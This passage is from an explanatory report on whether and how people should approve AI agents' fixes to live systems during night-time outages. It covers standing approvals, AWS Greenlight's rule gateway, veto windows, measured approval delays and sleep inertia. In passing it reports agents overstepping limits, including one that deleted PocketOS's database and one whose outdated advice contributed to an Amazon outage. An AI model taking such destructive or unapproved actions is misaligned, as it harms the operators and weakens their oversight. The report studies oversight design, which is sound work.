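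Amazon has also had an incident despite having a person between the agent and the system. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes several serious outages of Amazon's retail site within a week in March 2026, one of which lasted six hours. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that only one of the incidents under discussion involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements afterwards.

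The engineer was as free to ignore the advice as any approver would have been. But a reader can't tell from a well-written recommendation that the wiki page behind it is out of date. A reviewer paged at night would have caught the error only if they already knew how the system had changed or checked the wiki against the system itself.

### Who answers for a bad fix

Approval also creates a record of who is responsible. If a fix goes wrong, the company can see who allowed it, when, and on what evidence. Customers, auditors and managers may want to know this.

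A company can get part of that record without approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want every agent to have its own identity, separate from any person's, and a log of its actions that nobody can alter. Such a log shows which agent moved the traffic, but not that anyone judged the move worth the risk. Supporters of approval want a person to have made that judgement.

The main objection is that an approver may be blamed without having had any real control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents involving automated systems, called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb the impact of a crash. An engineer who woke up three minutes ago and cannot test the agent's diagnosis is in much the same position, and their approval records who allowed the change but adds little protection.

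The argument over Kiro shows how easily a person gets blamed. Amazon called the December interruption user error. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same mistake, but pointed out that an AI agent had made it. AWS employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. An engineer who doesn't know how much access an agent has inherited can hardly control how the agent uses it.

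The problem may get worse as agents improve. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that engineers safely learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. If agents handle those incidents, the people who approve the difficult fixes will have had less practice. Keeping the approval step doesn't solve this. Palcuie asks what an engineer has learned if Claude finds the fault and suggests a rollback, the engineer approves it, and it works. Google's engineers, however, consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially, and want people to design the limits within which agents act.

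Supporters can answer that holding approvers responsible is fair if they have the means to judge. Somarouthu's engineers nearly do, because they can open the query behind each of the agent's claims. An approver also needs enough time to look and the freedom to refuse. That freedom is hard to guarantee during an outage, because a rejection is also on record, and if the agent was right, anyone reading the log can see how much longer the service stayed down. An engineer who approves a bad fix can at least point to the agent's recommendation.

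## The case for moving approval before or after the incident

An engineer who has to approve or reject an action at 3:47 AM, with the service down and the answer on record, is deciding at about the worst possible time. A third group agrees that a person should decide what an agent may do to a live system, but wants that decision made at a better time. The person could decide on a weekday afternoon before the incident or on the morning after it, and sometimes a colleague who is already awake can decide during the outage. Teams can combine these arrangements, which each save part of the wait but have different problems.

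### Free reads and gated changes

The approval wait is easiest to remove for commands that only read information from the system. Elastic advises pausing for approval immediately before the first step that increases impact. An agent can search logs, classify the fault and open a draft case without changing the failing service, so it can do all of this before it needs approval.

Letting an agent run read-only queries without approval saves more time when a diagnosis takes more queries. If a diagnosis takes six queries and each waits two minutes for a person, the approvals add 12 minutes to the outage before anyone sees a proposed fix. If read-only queries need no approval, the engineer reviews only the fix.

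Microsoft's agent can read without approval, but if it lacks permission to read a particular resource, it stops and asks for access, just as it does for changes. So even a team that picks the right mode can have an agent waiting at night to open a log. In one demonstration, a read-only command waited 32 minutes. Teams can prevent these delays by granting read access beforehand and replaying an old incident during the day to see where the agent gets stuck.

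Reads can do harm too. A heavy query can slow down a database that is already under strain, and logs sometimes contain customer data that an agent might copy into a ticket or chat message. Microsoft lets administrators attach checks that run before or after particular tool calls, which can catch some of these problems. Letting agents read without approval does not shorten the wait for approval of the fix.

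### Standing approvals

A *standing approval* is permission given in advance for a defined type of action under stated conditions. IT departments have long used a similar arrangement called a "standard change", a routine change that doesn't need new approval each time. For an agent, the team writes the approval on an ordinary working day. When an alert fires at night, the agent checks whether all the written conditions hold. If they do, it acts and checks the result; otherwise, it pages the engineer.

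Here is what a standing approval might contain for a web service with four identical copies, none of which holds information between requests:

| Part | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Restart one copy | A more drastic fix |
| Condition | Memory above 90% for ten minutes on that copy, and the other three healthy | A fault that affects every copy |
| Scope | One copy at a time | Taking the whole service offline |
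| Rate | At most two restarts an hour | An agent stuck in a loop |
| Repetition | Page the engineer instead of restarting the same copy a third time in a day | Restarts that hide a growing fault |
| Expiry | 90 days, or sooner if the service changes | A rule that no longer fits |

The condition is a set of measurements, so the trigger depends less on the agent's diagnosis and is more like a relay's. The limits also cap the damage, and a team can calculate that cap without knowing how often its agent is wrong. Four copies provide 240 copy-minutes of service an hour. If a restart takes one copy offline for a minute, two restarts remove 2 of those 240, or less than 1%, even if both are mistakes.

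The cap holds only if a restart has no lasting effect. The limits on the ordering service from the last section would still allow two restarts an hour even if each one might lose customers' orders. Whether an action qualifies depends on how the harm from a wrong one compares with the harm from waiting, and a break-even rule can help sort the actions.

Actions approved separately can also have a combined effect that nobody approved. One approval might allow the agent to restart a copy of a service, and another might allow it to move traffic between regions. If the agent does both at once, the remaining copies may have too little capacity. Teams therefore need limits that apply to all the agent's actions together, like the one AWS is adding on how much capacity a load balancer can remove.

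Teams also have to decide when to give an action standing approval. Elastic describes four stages, in which an agent first gathers evidence, then recommends a step, then asks before acting, and finally acts alone on one proven class of incident. Andrew Lee of NeuBird told KubeFM that most customers he talks to want to set their own thresholds for human approval.

Elastic warns against dropping the approval step after a few successes. It recommends that teams track how often reviewers accept or change proposals, how long requests wait for an answer, how often the service improves afterwards, and how often someone has to undo the action. Rubber-stamp approvals would inflate the acceptance rate but not the rate at which the service recovers.

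### What AWS Greenlight proves

Written limits are of little use if an agent can ignore them. On December 1, 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that checks agents' actions against a company's rules. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) presents it as a way to stop agents from constantly waiting for people.

Matt Garman, who runs AWS, made the case for it with arithmetic. He said an agent that makes a mistake on 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, according to Mzekandaba (2026) in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*. (The figure is nearer 37% if mistakes are independent.) Outage repairs usually take far fewer steps. The same agent would have a 98% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, so this argument matters more for long business tasks than for a restart at night.

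*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service in which a language model drafts rules for an AI agent from material a team selects, such as runbooks, security standards and records of past tool calls. Greenlight then applies *automated reasoning*, which uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules and assumptions. It looks for rules that conflict and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a new rule, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

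Once the team has approved the rules, a gateway outside the agent checks each tool call and blocks any call that breaks the rules. The agent cannot change the rules or reach any tool or network destination that the team hasn't allowed.

This goes further than a list of permitted commands. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says the service examines every order in which an agent could call its tools. Testing would cover only the sequences somebody thought to try. Dickson also says a rule can depend on what has already happened in the task, so an operations team could forbid an agent from restarting a second copy until the first has passed its health check.

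The proof covers only the rules as written, so an allowed action can still be wrong. Suppose a rule lets an agent add up to ten servers to a service. When Claude mistook a lost cache for a surge in traffic, it could have added ten servers without breaking that rule, and the outage would have continued. Dickson argues more generally that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.

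It also relies on the agent's tools, so if a health check wrongly reports that a copy has recovered, the gateway will allow the next restart. A rule about servers labelled "production" might not cover one labelled "prod". Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the CBINEWS article, adds that every relevant action has to pass through the checkpoint. Greenlight's block on unapproved destinations might have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, but only if that agent had been running behind Greenlight.

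Somebody also has to turn the company's intentions into rules. Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning* describes how hard it is for groups of people to agree on what a rule means. The article is about an AWS feature that translates a sentence into logic in several ways and has the user settle any differences. An engineer may discover a disagreement about a rule's meaning only when the gateway blocks a repair.

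Bellamkonda asks whether the service will allow an agent's action, block it or pass it to a person when no rule anticipated it. In an outage, a block keeps the service down, so a team would want the block to page someone. Dickson advises giving each rule a named owner and first running new rules in a mode that only records what they would have blocked. He would keep a person involved in any irreversible action until the team has reason to trust the rules.

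### What research on change approval found

Much of the evidence about when to approve changes predates AI agents. DORA, a software delivery research programme now part of Google, studied companies where changes need approval from a manager or a *change advisory board*, which is usually outside the team that wrote the change. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that this kind of approval is associated with slower delivery, and that DORA found no evidence linking more formal outside review to fewer failed changes. DORA recommends review by a colleague while the change is being written, backed by automated tests and monitoring.

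The finding on recovery time comes from *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by three of the researchers. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes their conclusion that outside approval was "negatively correlated" with restore time and had no correlation with the share of changes that fail. The researchers meant that performance was worse, although a negative correlation with restore time would literally mean faster recovery. They go on to call outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

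These results come from surveys. The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) draws on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals and uses cluster analysis to group teams with similar delivery performance. That total covers the whole research programme, not just one year's questions about approval. Respondents reported their own teams' performance, and the surveys can't show that boards cause slow recovery. Companies with old, fragile systems may recover slowly and also be more likely to set up a board.

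The finding is weaker still for emergency fixes. DORA attributes it to slow approval, which leads teams to save up changes and release them in large, riskier batches. An outage repair is normally one small change, so batching hardly applies and the only remaining harm is the delay. An on-call engineer who knows the service is also more like the reviewing colleague DORA describes than an approval board. The finding is stronger evidence against Microsoft's suggestion that managers should hold the role that can approve an agent's actions. DORA wants the regular process to be fast enough for emergencies, so that teams don't need a separate one.

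The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, reviewed the technology changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. Out-Law News reports that 1.5% of emergency changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.6% of all changes. The regulator thought firms might have been more alert to risk in an emergency. Emergency changes may also be smaller. People made these changes, so the figures don't show how often an AI agent's changes would cause incidents.

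The boards in that review approved over 90% of the major changes they saw, and at some firms the board had never rejected one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The law firm Osborne Clarke calls this rubber-stamping. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that, since more than 96% of major changes caused no incident. Even so, a board that never rejects a change is probably not catching many bad ones.

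In its own summary, the FCA says that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes, and it didn't conclude that firms should give up control. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021), one suggestion from the review was to automate the approval of smaller operational changes. That is close to a standing approval, and it keeps people's attention for the larger changes.

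### Veto windows and silence

With a *veto window*, the agent announces a fix, waits for a fixed time, and then runs it unless a person objects. An unanswered request delays the fix only for that fixed time, whereas under ordinary approval it leaves the service down until someone responds.

The length of the objection window is hard to set. If an engineer needs five minutes to log in and three to read the proposal, a five-minute window ends before they can read it. A ten-minute window gives them enough time, but if they agree with the fix and say nothing, the service stays down for ten minutes instead of the eight that ordinary approval would have taken. Letting the engineer approve early avoids the extra wait, but the window then saves time only when nobody answers, which means the fix runs without anyone having checked it.

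Engineers can consent to a proposal only if they know about it and have a chance to refuse it, so silence from a sleeping engineer is not consent. An agent that gets no reply can't tell whether the engineer has read the proposal and agrees, is still reading, or never heard the phone. Elastic says requests should expire without running if nobody answers in time.

A team could start the window only when someone acknowledges the request, and page the secondary engineer if nobody does. An acknowledgment shows that a person has seen the request, though people can acknowledge a page half asleep and then fall back asleep. The agent should also repeat its measurements before acting, since the fault may have changed between 3:50 and 4:00 and need a different fix.

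Even with these repairs, the veto window is an awkward compromise between the other arrangements. An action that is safe enough to run without anyone checking it would run sooner under a standing approval, and ten minutes without an objection don't make an unsafe action any safer. Veto windows make most sense during working hours, when several engineers are at their desks and one of them is likely to object to a bad idea.

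### Holding actions

An agent can restore service before anyone repairs the fault. A *holding action* reduces the harm to customers without fixing the cause. The agent might divert traffic to a healthy region or switch off a recently changed feature, which GitLab already lets its engineers do without asking. It would then check that customers are getting normal service and page the engineer, which can wait until morning if the holding action is stable. The engineer can then examine the lasting fix without an outage in progress.

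Letting an agent divert traffic without waiting for approval removes nearly all the approval delay that customers would notice. It also demands less of the agent, which needs to know which region is failing but not why. That matters because agents such as Diviner often miss the exact cause.

The healthy region needs enough spare capacity for the extra traffic. If two regions of equal size each run at 45% of capacity, one can take over and run at 90%. At 55% each, the remaining region would need 110% of its capacity and would probably fail as well. An agent can check this before it acts, and a standing approval can require the check every time, since the load changes over the day.

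Some faults persist or spread when traffic moves to another region. If a particular kind of request is crashing the servers, diverting it will crash the second region too. If bad data has already been copied to both regions, customers will see the same errors in either. The agent can limit the damage by moving a small share of traffic first, perhaps 5%, and watching the error rate before it moves the rest.

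A holding action also uses up the team's spare capacity. While one region carries everything, no other region can take over if it fails, so a team that leaves the lasting fix until morning risks a second outage overnight. Restarting a program can also erase the evidence in its memory needed to explain the fault. An agent that plans a restart should first save a copy of that memory, if the service can wait that long.

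### Acting first and reviewing in the morning

In the *act-then-review* arrangement, the agent applies its fix immediately, which eliminates approval latency. Before acting, it records the current state of the system and confirms that it can undo the fix. Afterwards it checks the service, undoes the fix if the service hasn't improved, and pages an engineer only if that also fails. In the morning, a person reads the record and decides whether to keep the change.

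Elastic argues that a reviewer who comes in after the fix can only ratify what has already happened. That is true of the outage itself, but the reviewer can still reverse a fix that had side effects, replace a restart with a proper repair, or withdraw the agent's permission to do the same thing again. Withdrawing permission matters most when the same alarm goes off every week.

The team needs to have already tested how to undo the action. A saved copy of the old configuration is reassuring only if someone has restored the service from it, and Palcuie's example of a backup database that nobody ever tried applies here too. Some actions can't be undone. Switching to the previous version of a program won't recover orders that the new version lost or recall messages it sent to customers.

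Damage can also build up before anyone reviews the change. If an agent makes a wrong change at 3:47 and the review starts at 9:00, the change has more than five hours to do harm that the automatic checks don't measure. For example, error rates might look normal while the service writes wrong prices into customers' orders. Undoing the change at 9:00 would prevent more wrong prices, but someone would still have to find and correct the affected orders.

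The period for undoing an agent's action has to be longer than the longest gap between reviews, including weekends and public holidays. Railway now keeps deleted data recoverable for 48 hours. If an agent deletes something at 3:47 on Saturday morning and nobody reviews its work until 9:00 on Monday, more than 53 hours will have passed and the data may be gone.

By the next morning's review, the service is running again, so the agent's fix looks right even if the fault cleared by itself. A reviewer who sees only the alert, the action and the recovery will tend to credit the agent. To judge the action, they have to ask what evidence the agent had when it acted and whether the measurements had already begun to improve.

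### A colleague who is awake

Large companies can keep approval during the incident without waking anyone. When it is 3:47 AM in San Francisco, it is usually 11:47 AM in London. If engineers in both cities share responsibility for a service, the agent can send its request to the office where it is daytime. Engineers call this *follow the sun*, and Google's *Being On-Call* recommends it because night shifts harm people's health.

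A colleague who is already awake needs as long to read and decide as a sleeping engineer would, but gets to a computer much sooner. Suppose the page goes out with the alert, the agent needs two minutes for its diagnosis, and the reviewer needs three to read it. If a sleeping engineer takes five minutes to log in, approval comes six minutes after the diagnosis is ready. A colleague who is at their desk within a minute can approve it in three. They are also fully awake when they start reading, which may matter more than the three minutes saved if tired reviewers miss errors.

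Few small companies can afford on-call teams in two time zones. Google suggests at least six engineers at each of two sites, or 12 for one on-call rota, and OneUptime has 22 engineers in all. Even with two sites, an alarm can arrive outside working hours at both. When it is 2:33 AM on a Sunday in Seattle, it is 10:33 AM in London, and the engineer on duty there may be out with their family and away from a laptop.

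The colleague must also know the service well enough to reject a bad fix that looks plausible. If engineers in both offices release changes to the same system and hand over properly at the end of each shift, the person in London may know as much as the person asleep in San Francisco. If the London engineers only cover San Francisco's nights, they may never have seen the service fail. They would then be outside reviewers of the kind DORA studied, with little to go on except the agent's explanation.

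## How many minutes approval adds to an outage

Paging earlier, asking a colleague in another time zone and approving actions in advance can save at most the time that approval takes. That time is hard to find in public records, which tend to show when an alert fired and when the service recovered but not when an agent asked for permission. In *Reactive Incident Response with Azure SRE Agent*, a Microsoft blog post, Samaddar (2026) broke two systems on purpose, had the agent repair them in review mode and logged the approvals.

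### Two staged faults

In the first test, a script cut a web application off from its database. The alert fired at 07:59:35, and the agent acknowledged it a second later. By 08:10, the agent had found that all 80 of the application's recent database calls had failed, checked that the network was working, and traced the failures to a setting that blocked public access to the database. Samaddar approved a repair at 08:16, choosing the quickest option, which was also the least secure. The agent made the change within a minute and had confirmed the recovery by 08:20.

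In the second test, a script overloaded the processor of a virtual machine. The alert fired at 16:16:18. The agent asked for approval to list the ten programs that had used the most processor time, although listing them changes nothing on the machine. It probably asked because it used Run Command, an Azure feature that can run any script on a machine and that the agent later used to stop programs.

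Samaddar approved the request at 16:48, almost 32 minutes after the alert. The agent had its list 30 seconds later and had picked out two runaway programs by 16:51. Samaddar took one more minute to approve stopping them, and the agent confirmed the recovery at 16:55.

| | Database test | Processor test |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to confirmed recovery | 20 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Waiting for approval | 6 minutes | 33 minutes |
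| Approval's share of the time | 29% | 85% |
| Recovery time without the waits | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |

The waits in the table are upper limits, because the logs record when Samaddar approved each request but not when it appeared on the screen. In the database test, the agent still had to write up its options after finding the cause at 08:10. If that took two minutes, the wait for approval was four minutes, not six.

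The recovery times understate how long the outages lasted because they start at the alert, not the fault. Samaddar tells readers who repeat the tests to expect five to ten minutes between causing the fault and seeing the alert. With those minutes included, the database outage lasted 25 to 30 minutes, and approval took up 20% to 24% of it.

Samaddar's summary also lists the agent's time to find the cause in the processor test as about three minutes. According to the log, the agent found it almost 35 minutes after the alert. The three minutes are counted from Samaddar's approval of the first command, so anyone comparing agents by that figure would miss the longest delay in either test.

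The test involved two staged faults and one operator who knew they were coming, so it can't show how long approval usually takes. Samaddar doesn't explain the 32-minute wait, which may have been due to something as simple as a lunch break or a meeting. Still, the test shows that a team can spend far more time waiting for approval to run a harmless query than making the repair.

### From the page to a decision

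A broader estimate has to start with how quickly engineers respond to pages. Much of the data comes from companies that sell incident software and describes their own customers.

PagerDuty's *The State of Digital Operations* (2021) draws on a platform used by more than 16,000 companies. Among the larger accounts, the mean time to acknowledge an incident fell from six minutes to under four over several years of using the software. These figures are dated, and they may leave out the worst cases, because the report concentrates on critical incidents and its definition excludes any that nobody acknowledged within four hours. PagerDuty also counts how often engineers are interrupted during working hours, evenings and sleeping hours, but doesn't compare how quickly they acknowledge pages at those times.

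An engineer can acknowledge an alert with one tap on a phone, so the acknowledgement is a poor indication of when they can judge a fix. *What does good incident management look like?*, an analysis of more than 100,000 incidents by the rival company incident.io, instead measures the time from the alert to the first message a person sends in the incident's chat channel. The company reasons that by then somebody has reached a laptop and logged in.

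| Company size | Alert to first human message | Alert to confirmed incident | Pages passed on because nobody answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 250 employees | 4.1 minutes | 13.0 minutes | 16% |
| 250 to 999 | 4.4 minutes | 17.1 minutes | 17% |
| 1,000 or more | 4.7 minutes | 19.9 minutes | 16% |

An approver is probably ready to decide at some time between those in the first two columns. A typical engineer is online after four or five minutes but may have read nothing by then, and the team takes 13 to 20 minutes to establish that the alert points to a real incident. An agent that presents its evidence well could save the engineer much of that checking, but an engineer who insists on confirming the fault independently might still have to do most of it.

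The first message is also an imperfect sign of readiness. An engineer can type "looking" before opening a graph, or investigate for ten minutes before writing anything. The message may also come from a colleague who isn't authorized to approve a fix. Because incident.io takes each customer's median and then the median of those medians, a company with a handful of incidents counts as much as one with thousands.

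Overnight incidents took nearly twice as long to reach the first message. The text gives no hourly values, but the chart's scale stops at 400 seconds, so the typical overnight figure is probably no more than about seven minutes. This is thin evidence for comparing day and night. It comes from one vendor, covers only the start of the response, and reports medians, which don't show the longest delays, such as when an engineer sleeps through the call.

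Another of the company's publications, *MTTA tracking and reporting* (2026), gives a hypothetical example of a team that acknowledges urgent alerts in 2 minutes at noon and 22 minutes at 2 AM. The guide also warns that some engineers acknowledge a page to stop the timer and then go back to sleep, which makes them look like the fastest responders on the team in the records.

An engineer may still take a long time to act after starting to read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recounts a case disclosed by OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. The run ended 2.5 hours later. This was an AI run, not a service outage, and the reviewers may have had more to decide than yes or no. But reporting only the three minutes before the review began would leave out nearly all of the human delay.

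*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) states that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the total response time in coordinated responses to security incidents. The researchers timed their own software, which took less than two minutes per analysis even with the slowest model, but they give no measurements of how long people took.

These figures allow a rough estimate for a night-time approval. Suppose the engineer takes seven minutes to get online and three to read the proposal and decide. If the page goes out only when the proposal is ready, approval adds ten minutes. If the page goes out with the alert and the agent takes two minutes to diagnose the problem, approval adds eight. If the agent takes 13 and a half minutes, as Somarouthu's did on that Sunday morning, the engineer is already online when it finishes, so approval adds only the three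 minutes of reading and deciding. Those three minutes are an assumption, and all these estimates depend on the first person paged answering.

### When the first person does not answer

In incident.io's data, about one page in six moves to the next person because the first didn't respond. The wait then depends mostly on a setting in the paging software. If each person has a fixed time to answer, *k* people in a row miss the page, and the next person takes *W* minutes to get online, the total is

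time until someone is online = *k* × timeout + *W*.

The table uses seven minutes for *W*. Thirty minutes is PagerDuty's default timeout.

| Who misses the page | 5-minute timeout | 15-minute timeout | 30-minute timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| The first person | 12 minutes | 22 minutes | 37 minutes |
| The first two people | 17 minutes | 37 minutes | 67 minutes |

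A team that keeps the default 30-minute timeout may never notice the delay in its median wait. If 16% of pages go unanswered at first, the timeout adds nearly five minutes to the average wait (0.16 × 30) but hardly changes the median, because the first person paged answers most pages. A five-minute timeout would add less than one minute to the average.

If a team shortens the timeout further, to one minute, the software may wake the second engineer while the first is still looking for the phone. Teams that often wake both engineers will have two tired people the next day instead of one.

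The formula also assumes that whoever acknowledges the page stays awake. In paging software from PagerDuty and the monitoring company Datadog, an acknowledgement ends the escalation, so the software doesn't page the next person if the first falls back asleep. A team can guard against this by putting a separate timer on the approval request, so that the software pages the next person if nobody has approved or rejected the fix within, say, ten minutes.

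A second wait begins when the engineer who answers can't decide alone. GitLab's *Measuring Success* describes a second tier of experts whom on-call engineers can page for help, with a goal of always responding in under 15 minutes. If an engineer takes seven minutes to get online and then pages an expert, nearly 22 minutes could pass before the expert reads anything, even though both people responded on time. The second wait would also occur at a company that follows Microsoft's advice to let first responders request actions but not approve them.

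### Waits that add little or no downtime

Waiting for approval adds downtime only if the service would have recovered sooner without the wait. Often it would have, as in the database test. In other incidents, something else delays recovery for just as long.

In the simplest case, software investigates while the engineer gets to a keyboard. *DrP* (2025) describes an older system at Meta that already works this way. It runs automated investigations and puts the results on the alert page for the engineer to read on arrival. In a simulated comparison of three investigations, the system left the engineer only the step of reading the results, which cut the number of steps by a factor of 4 in the simplest investigation and 20 in the most complex. The comparison counted steps, not minutes, so it doesn't show how much sooner anyone could have approved a fix.

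An engineer who takes seven minutes to get online would also be there by the time Diviner, Meta's newer agent, typically produces its first hypothesis. With a faster agent, more of those seven minutes would add to the outage.

The wait is also short when the approver is already working on the incident. In Samaddar's processor test, the first approval took 32 minutes. The second decision was riskier, since it stopped programs, but approval took one minute because Samaddar was by then at the screen.

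*What AI SRE Agents Actually Do in an Incident* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes a scenario in which an engineer approves a rollback in chat. The agent posts its proposal and evidence in the channel the engineer is already watching, and the engineer approves it by typing a short command, without opening a new screen or logging in again. Wondrasek writes for a consultancy and gives no measured times.

People usually get involved early in large outages. In the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses after 157 minutes. If an agent had prepared the repair and those engineers had spent two minutes reading it before giving permission, the reading would have equaled about 1% of that time.

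When repairs are slow, approval accounts for an even smaller share of the downtime. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. They measured the time from the start of each fault until engineers had mitigated it. The slowest quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours in April 2025 and more than about 49 hours in May. A ten-minute approval would be roughly half a percent of 32 hours.

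Much of this depends on the kind of repair. In 28% of the incidents, engineers had to make an urgent change to code or configuration, and these repairs took longest because the team had to check each change before releasing it. An approver can read a change while its tests are running, so if the tests take an hour and the reading takes ten minutes, approval adds no time to the outage.

In another 48% of the incidents, engineers only watched, often because the fault cleared by itself. An agent would have had nothing to submit for approval, or might have proposed an unnecessary fix. Restarts and traffic moves, the quick repairs for which a ten-minute wait would hurt most, ended only 13% of the incidents. Ranganathan and colleagues want to automate more of these but note that most repairs other than urgent changes still needed a person's judgement.

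That 13% comes from one unusual service, and a company that runs ordinary web applications may solve far more of its incidents with a restart. But for this team, if an agent had saved ten minutes on every restart and traffic move by acting without waiting for approval, but sped up nothing else, the other 87% of incidents would have lasted just as long.

### Measuring it from four timestamps

A team doesn't need a vendor's benchmark to find out how long its own approvals take. It can record four times for each request:

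1. The paging software contacts the approver.
2. The agent's proposal is ready to read.
3. The approver opens the proposal.
4. The approver approves or rejects it.

Approval latency is the time from the second timestamp to the fourth. The third timestamp separates the wait for a person from the time that person spends reading and deciding. The first timestamp shows whether paging someone earlier would have helped.

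Suppose an alert fires at 3:47. The agent has a proposal ready at 3:50 and pages the engineer, who opens it at 3:57 and approves it at 4:00. The approval latency is ten minutes, with seven spent reaching the engineer and three spent deciding. If the agent had paged the engineer at 3:47, the engineer could have opened the proposal at 3:54 and approved it at 3:57, saving three minutes. A clearer proposal could at most have saved part of the three minutes spent deciding.

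Samaddar's logs contain only the fourth of these times for certain, so the agent's preparation time can't be separated from the human wait. To estimate added downtime as well, a team has to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted at the second timestamp. If the repair also had to wait for tests or spare servers, the team should subtract the part of the approval wait that overlapped with that delay.

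Existing tools record some of these times. In *New ways to track MTTA* (2026), incident.io announced a timestamp that its software sets automatically when somebody first acknowledges a page. This is useful, but it can't replace the third timestamp, since people can acknowledge a page from bed. PagerDuty's *Activity Report Metrics* measures time to resolve from the acknowledgement, so if a page goes unanswered for 30 minutes and the repair then takes ten, the recorded time is ten minutes.

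When an incident involves several approvals, the team needs to record the total wait. Samaddar's processor test would count as 33 minutes of waiting, but a team that logged only the final approval would record one minute. Unanswered requests also need to stay in the data. If a request expires after 30 minutes, the team can record it as "more than 30" and rank it with the slowest.

The results are easiest to understand as a median and a 90th percentile, the time within which at least 90% of requests are approved. An average hides the difference between typical and slow approvals, just as it does for recovery times. Suppose that of 20 night-time requests, 11 took 4 minutes, 6 took 8 minutes, and 3 took 37 minutes because the first engineer missed the page. The average is about ten minutes, although no request took that amount of time. The median is 4 minutes and the 90th percentile is 37, and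 the escalation timeout explains the gap.

Several companies report response times in a similar way. Metabase, which makes data-analysis software, recommends the median and 90th percentile for acknowledgement times, and BigPanda's *on call analytics* adds the 95th. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* covers a rolling 30 days and reports the median recovery time, the share of serious incidents mitigated within 30 minutes, and the number that took more than 60 minutes. Counting slow approvals would also be useful, because a manager can ask about each one.

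Teams should report daytime and night-time approvals separately, using the approver's local time. A company with offices in London and San Francisco may have no night-time approvals for most of the week and several on a Sunday, and a combined figure would hide the Sunday ones. Small teams should also be careful with percentiles, because the slowest tenth of 20 requests is only two requests, and one dead phone battery can double the result. Reading the logs of those two requests to find out where the engineer was is more useful.

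## How well people judge a fix just after waking

If an engineer gets online seven minutes after a night-time page and takes three more to decide, they are judging the agent's fix within ten minutes of waking. Sleep inertia often lasts longer than that. Thinking is slowest in the first few minutes and then recovers gradually.

Sleep researchers have woken students, soldiers and doctors and tested them on arithmetic, reaction time and simulated emergencies. None of these studies tested engineers approving software fixes. In *Sleep inertia in aviation*, Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon (2024) consider applying such results hypothetical even for pilots, because the experiments were small and used tests that nobody had replicated.

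The broadest review, *Duration of Sleep Inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023), was done for aviation regulators who wanted to know how soon a pilot who has been asleep in flight can take over. It found 70 usable studies, 68 of them done in laboratories. Of the 45 that measured how long impairment lasts after waking, 36 found that it was gone within 35 minutes. The review recommends that the European regulator use 35 minutes as the average, but that seems closer to an upper limit, since four-fifths of those 45 studies found recovery by then. Only two of the 70 studies tested decision-making.

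### What makes it worse

The time of waking strongly affects how impaired people are. For *An endogenous circadian rhythm in sleep inertia results in greatest cognitive impairment* (2008), Scheer and colleagues had 12 adults live on a 28-hour day, so that they slept at every phase of their body clocks. The researchers woke them three times in each sleep period and gave them two-minute addition tests. The loss in performance was 3.6 times larger in the biological night, roughly 11 PM to 3 AM for these people, than in the biological afternoon. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* puts the worst period between 3 and 5 AM for someone who usually sleeps from 11 PM to 7 AM, and Microsoft's example alert at 3:47 AM falls in the middle of that period.

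The evidence on sleep stage is less settled, and paging software can't choose the stage anyway. According to the review *Sleep inertia*, people do worst after waking from deep sleep and best after waking from light sleep, with REM sleep, the stage of most vivid dreaming, in between. But only half of the 12 studies that Fischer and colleagues checked for a link with deep sleep found one.

Earlier sleep loss makes the impairment last longer. The aviation review describes an experiment by McHill and colleagues in which people allowed eight hours of sleep a day recovered within 10 to 20 minutes of waking, while people restricted to 5.6 hours were still impaired after 70 minutes.

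### Nights on call

On-call engineers are likely to be short of sleep even before a call wakes them. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners’ Sleep*, which counts information technology among the industries that rely on on-call work, reports that people sleep worse on call even when nobody calls. They don't know whether a call will come or what it will involve, and they worry about missing it.

Just telling people they are on call can disturb their sleep. In *The Intention to React to Sounds Induces Sleep Disturbances*, people given this instruction woke more often and spent more time awake, whether or not the researchers played any sounds. They also showed signs of lighter sleep. Among 13 medical interns in *On-Call Duty Effects on Sleep-State Physiological Stability in Male Medical Interns*, stable sleep fell from 28% of the night before a shift to 15% of the on-call night. In *The Cost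 of Inadequate Sleep among On-Call Workers in Australia*, 80% of 211 workers said they regularly slept less than seven hours when on call, compared with 66% on ordinary workdays.

Lighter sleep might make one awakening easier, but the lost sleep adds up. Suppose an engineer goes to bed at 11 PM, gets up at 7 AM, and is awake for an hour after pages at 1 and 4 AM. That leaves six hours of sleep in three pieces. A week of such nights averages close to the 5.6 hours a day at which McHill's volunteers needed more than an hour to recover after waking. The same person usually answers both pages, and the second comes at a worse time than the first.

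### Fighting fires from bed

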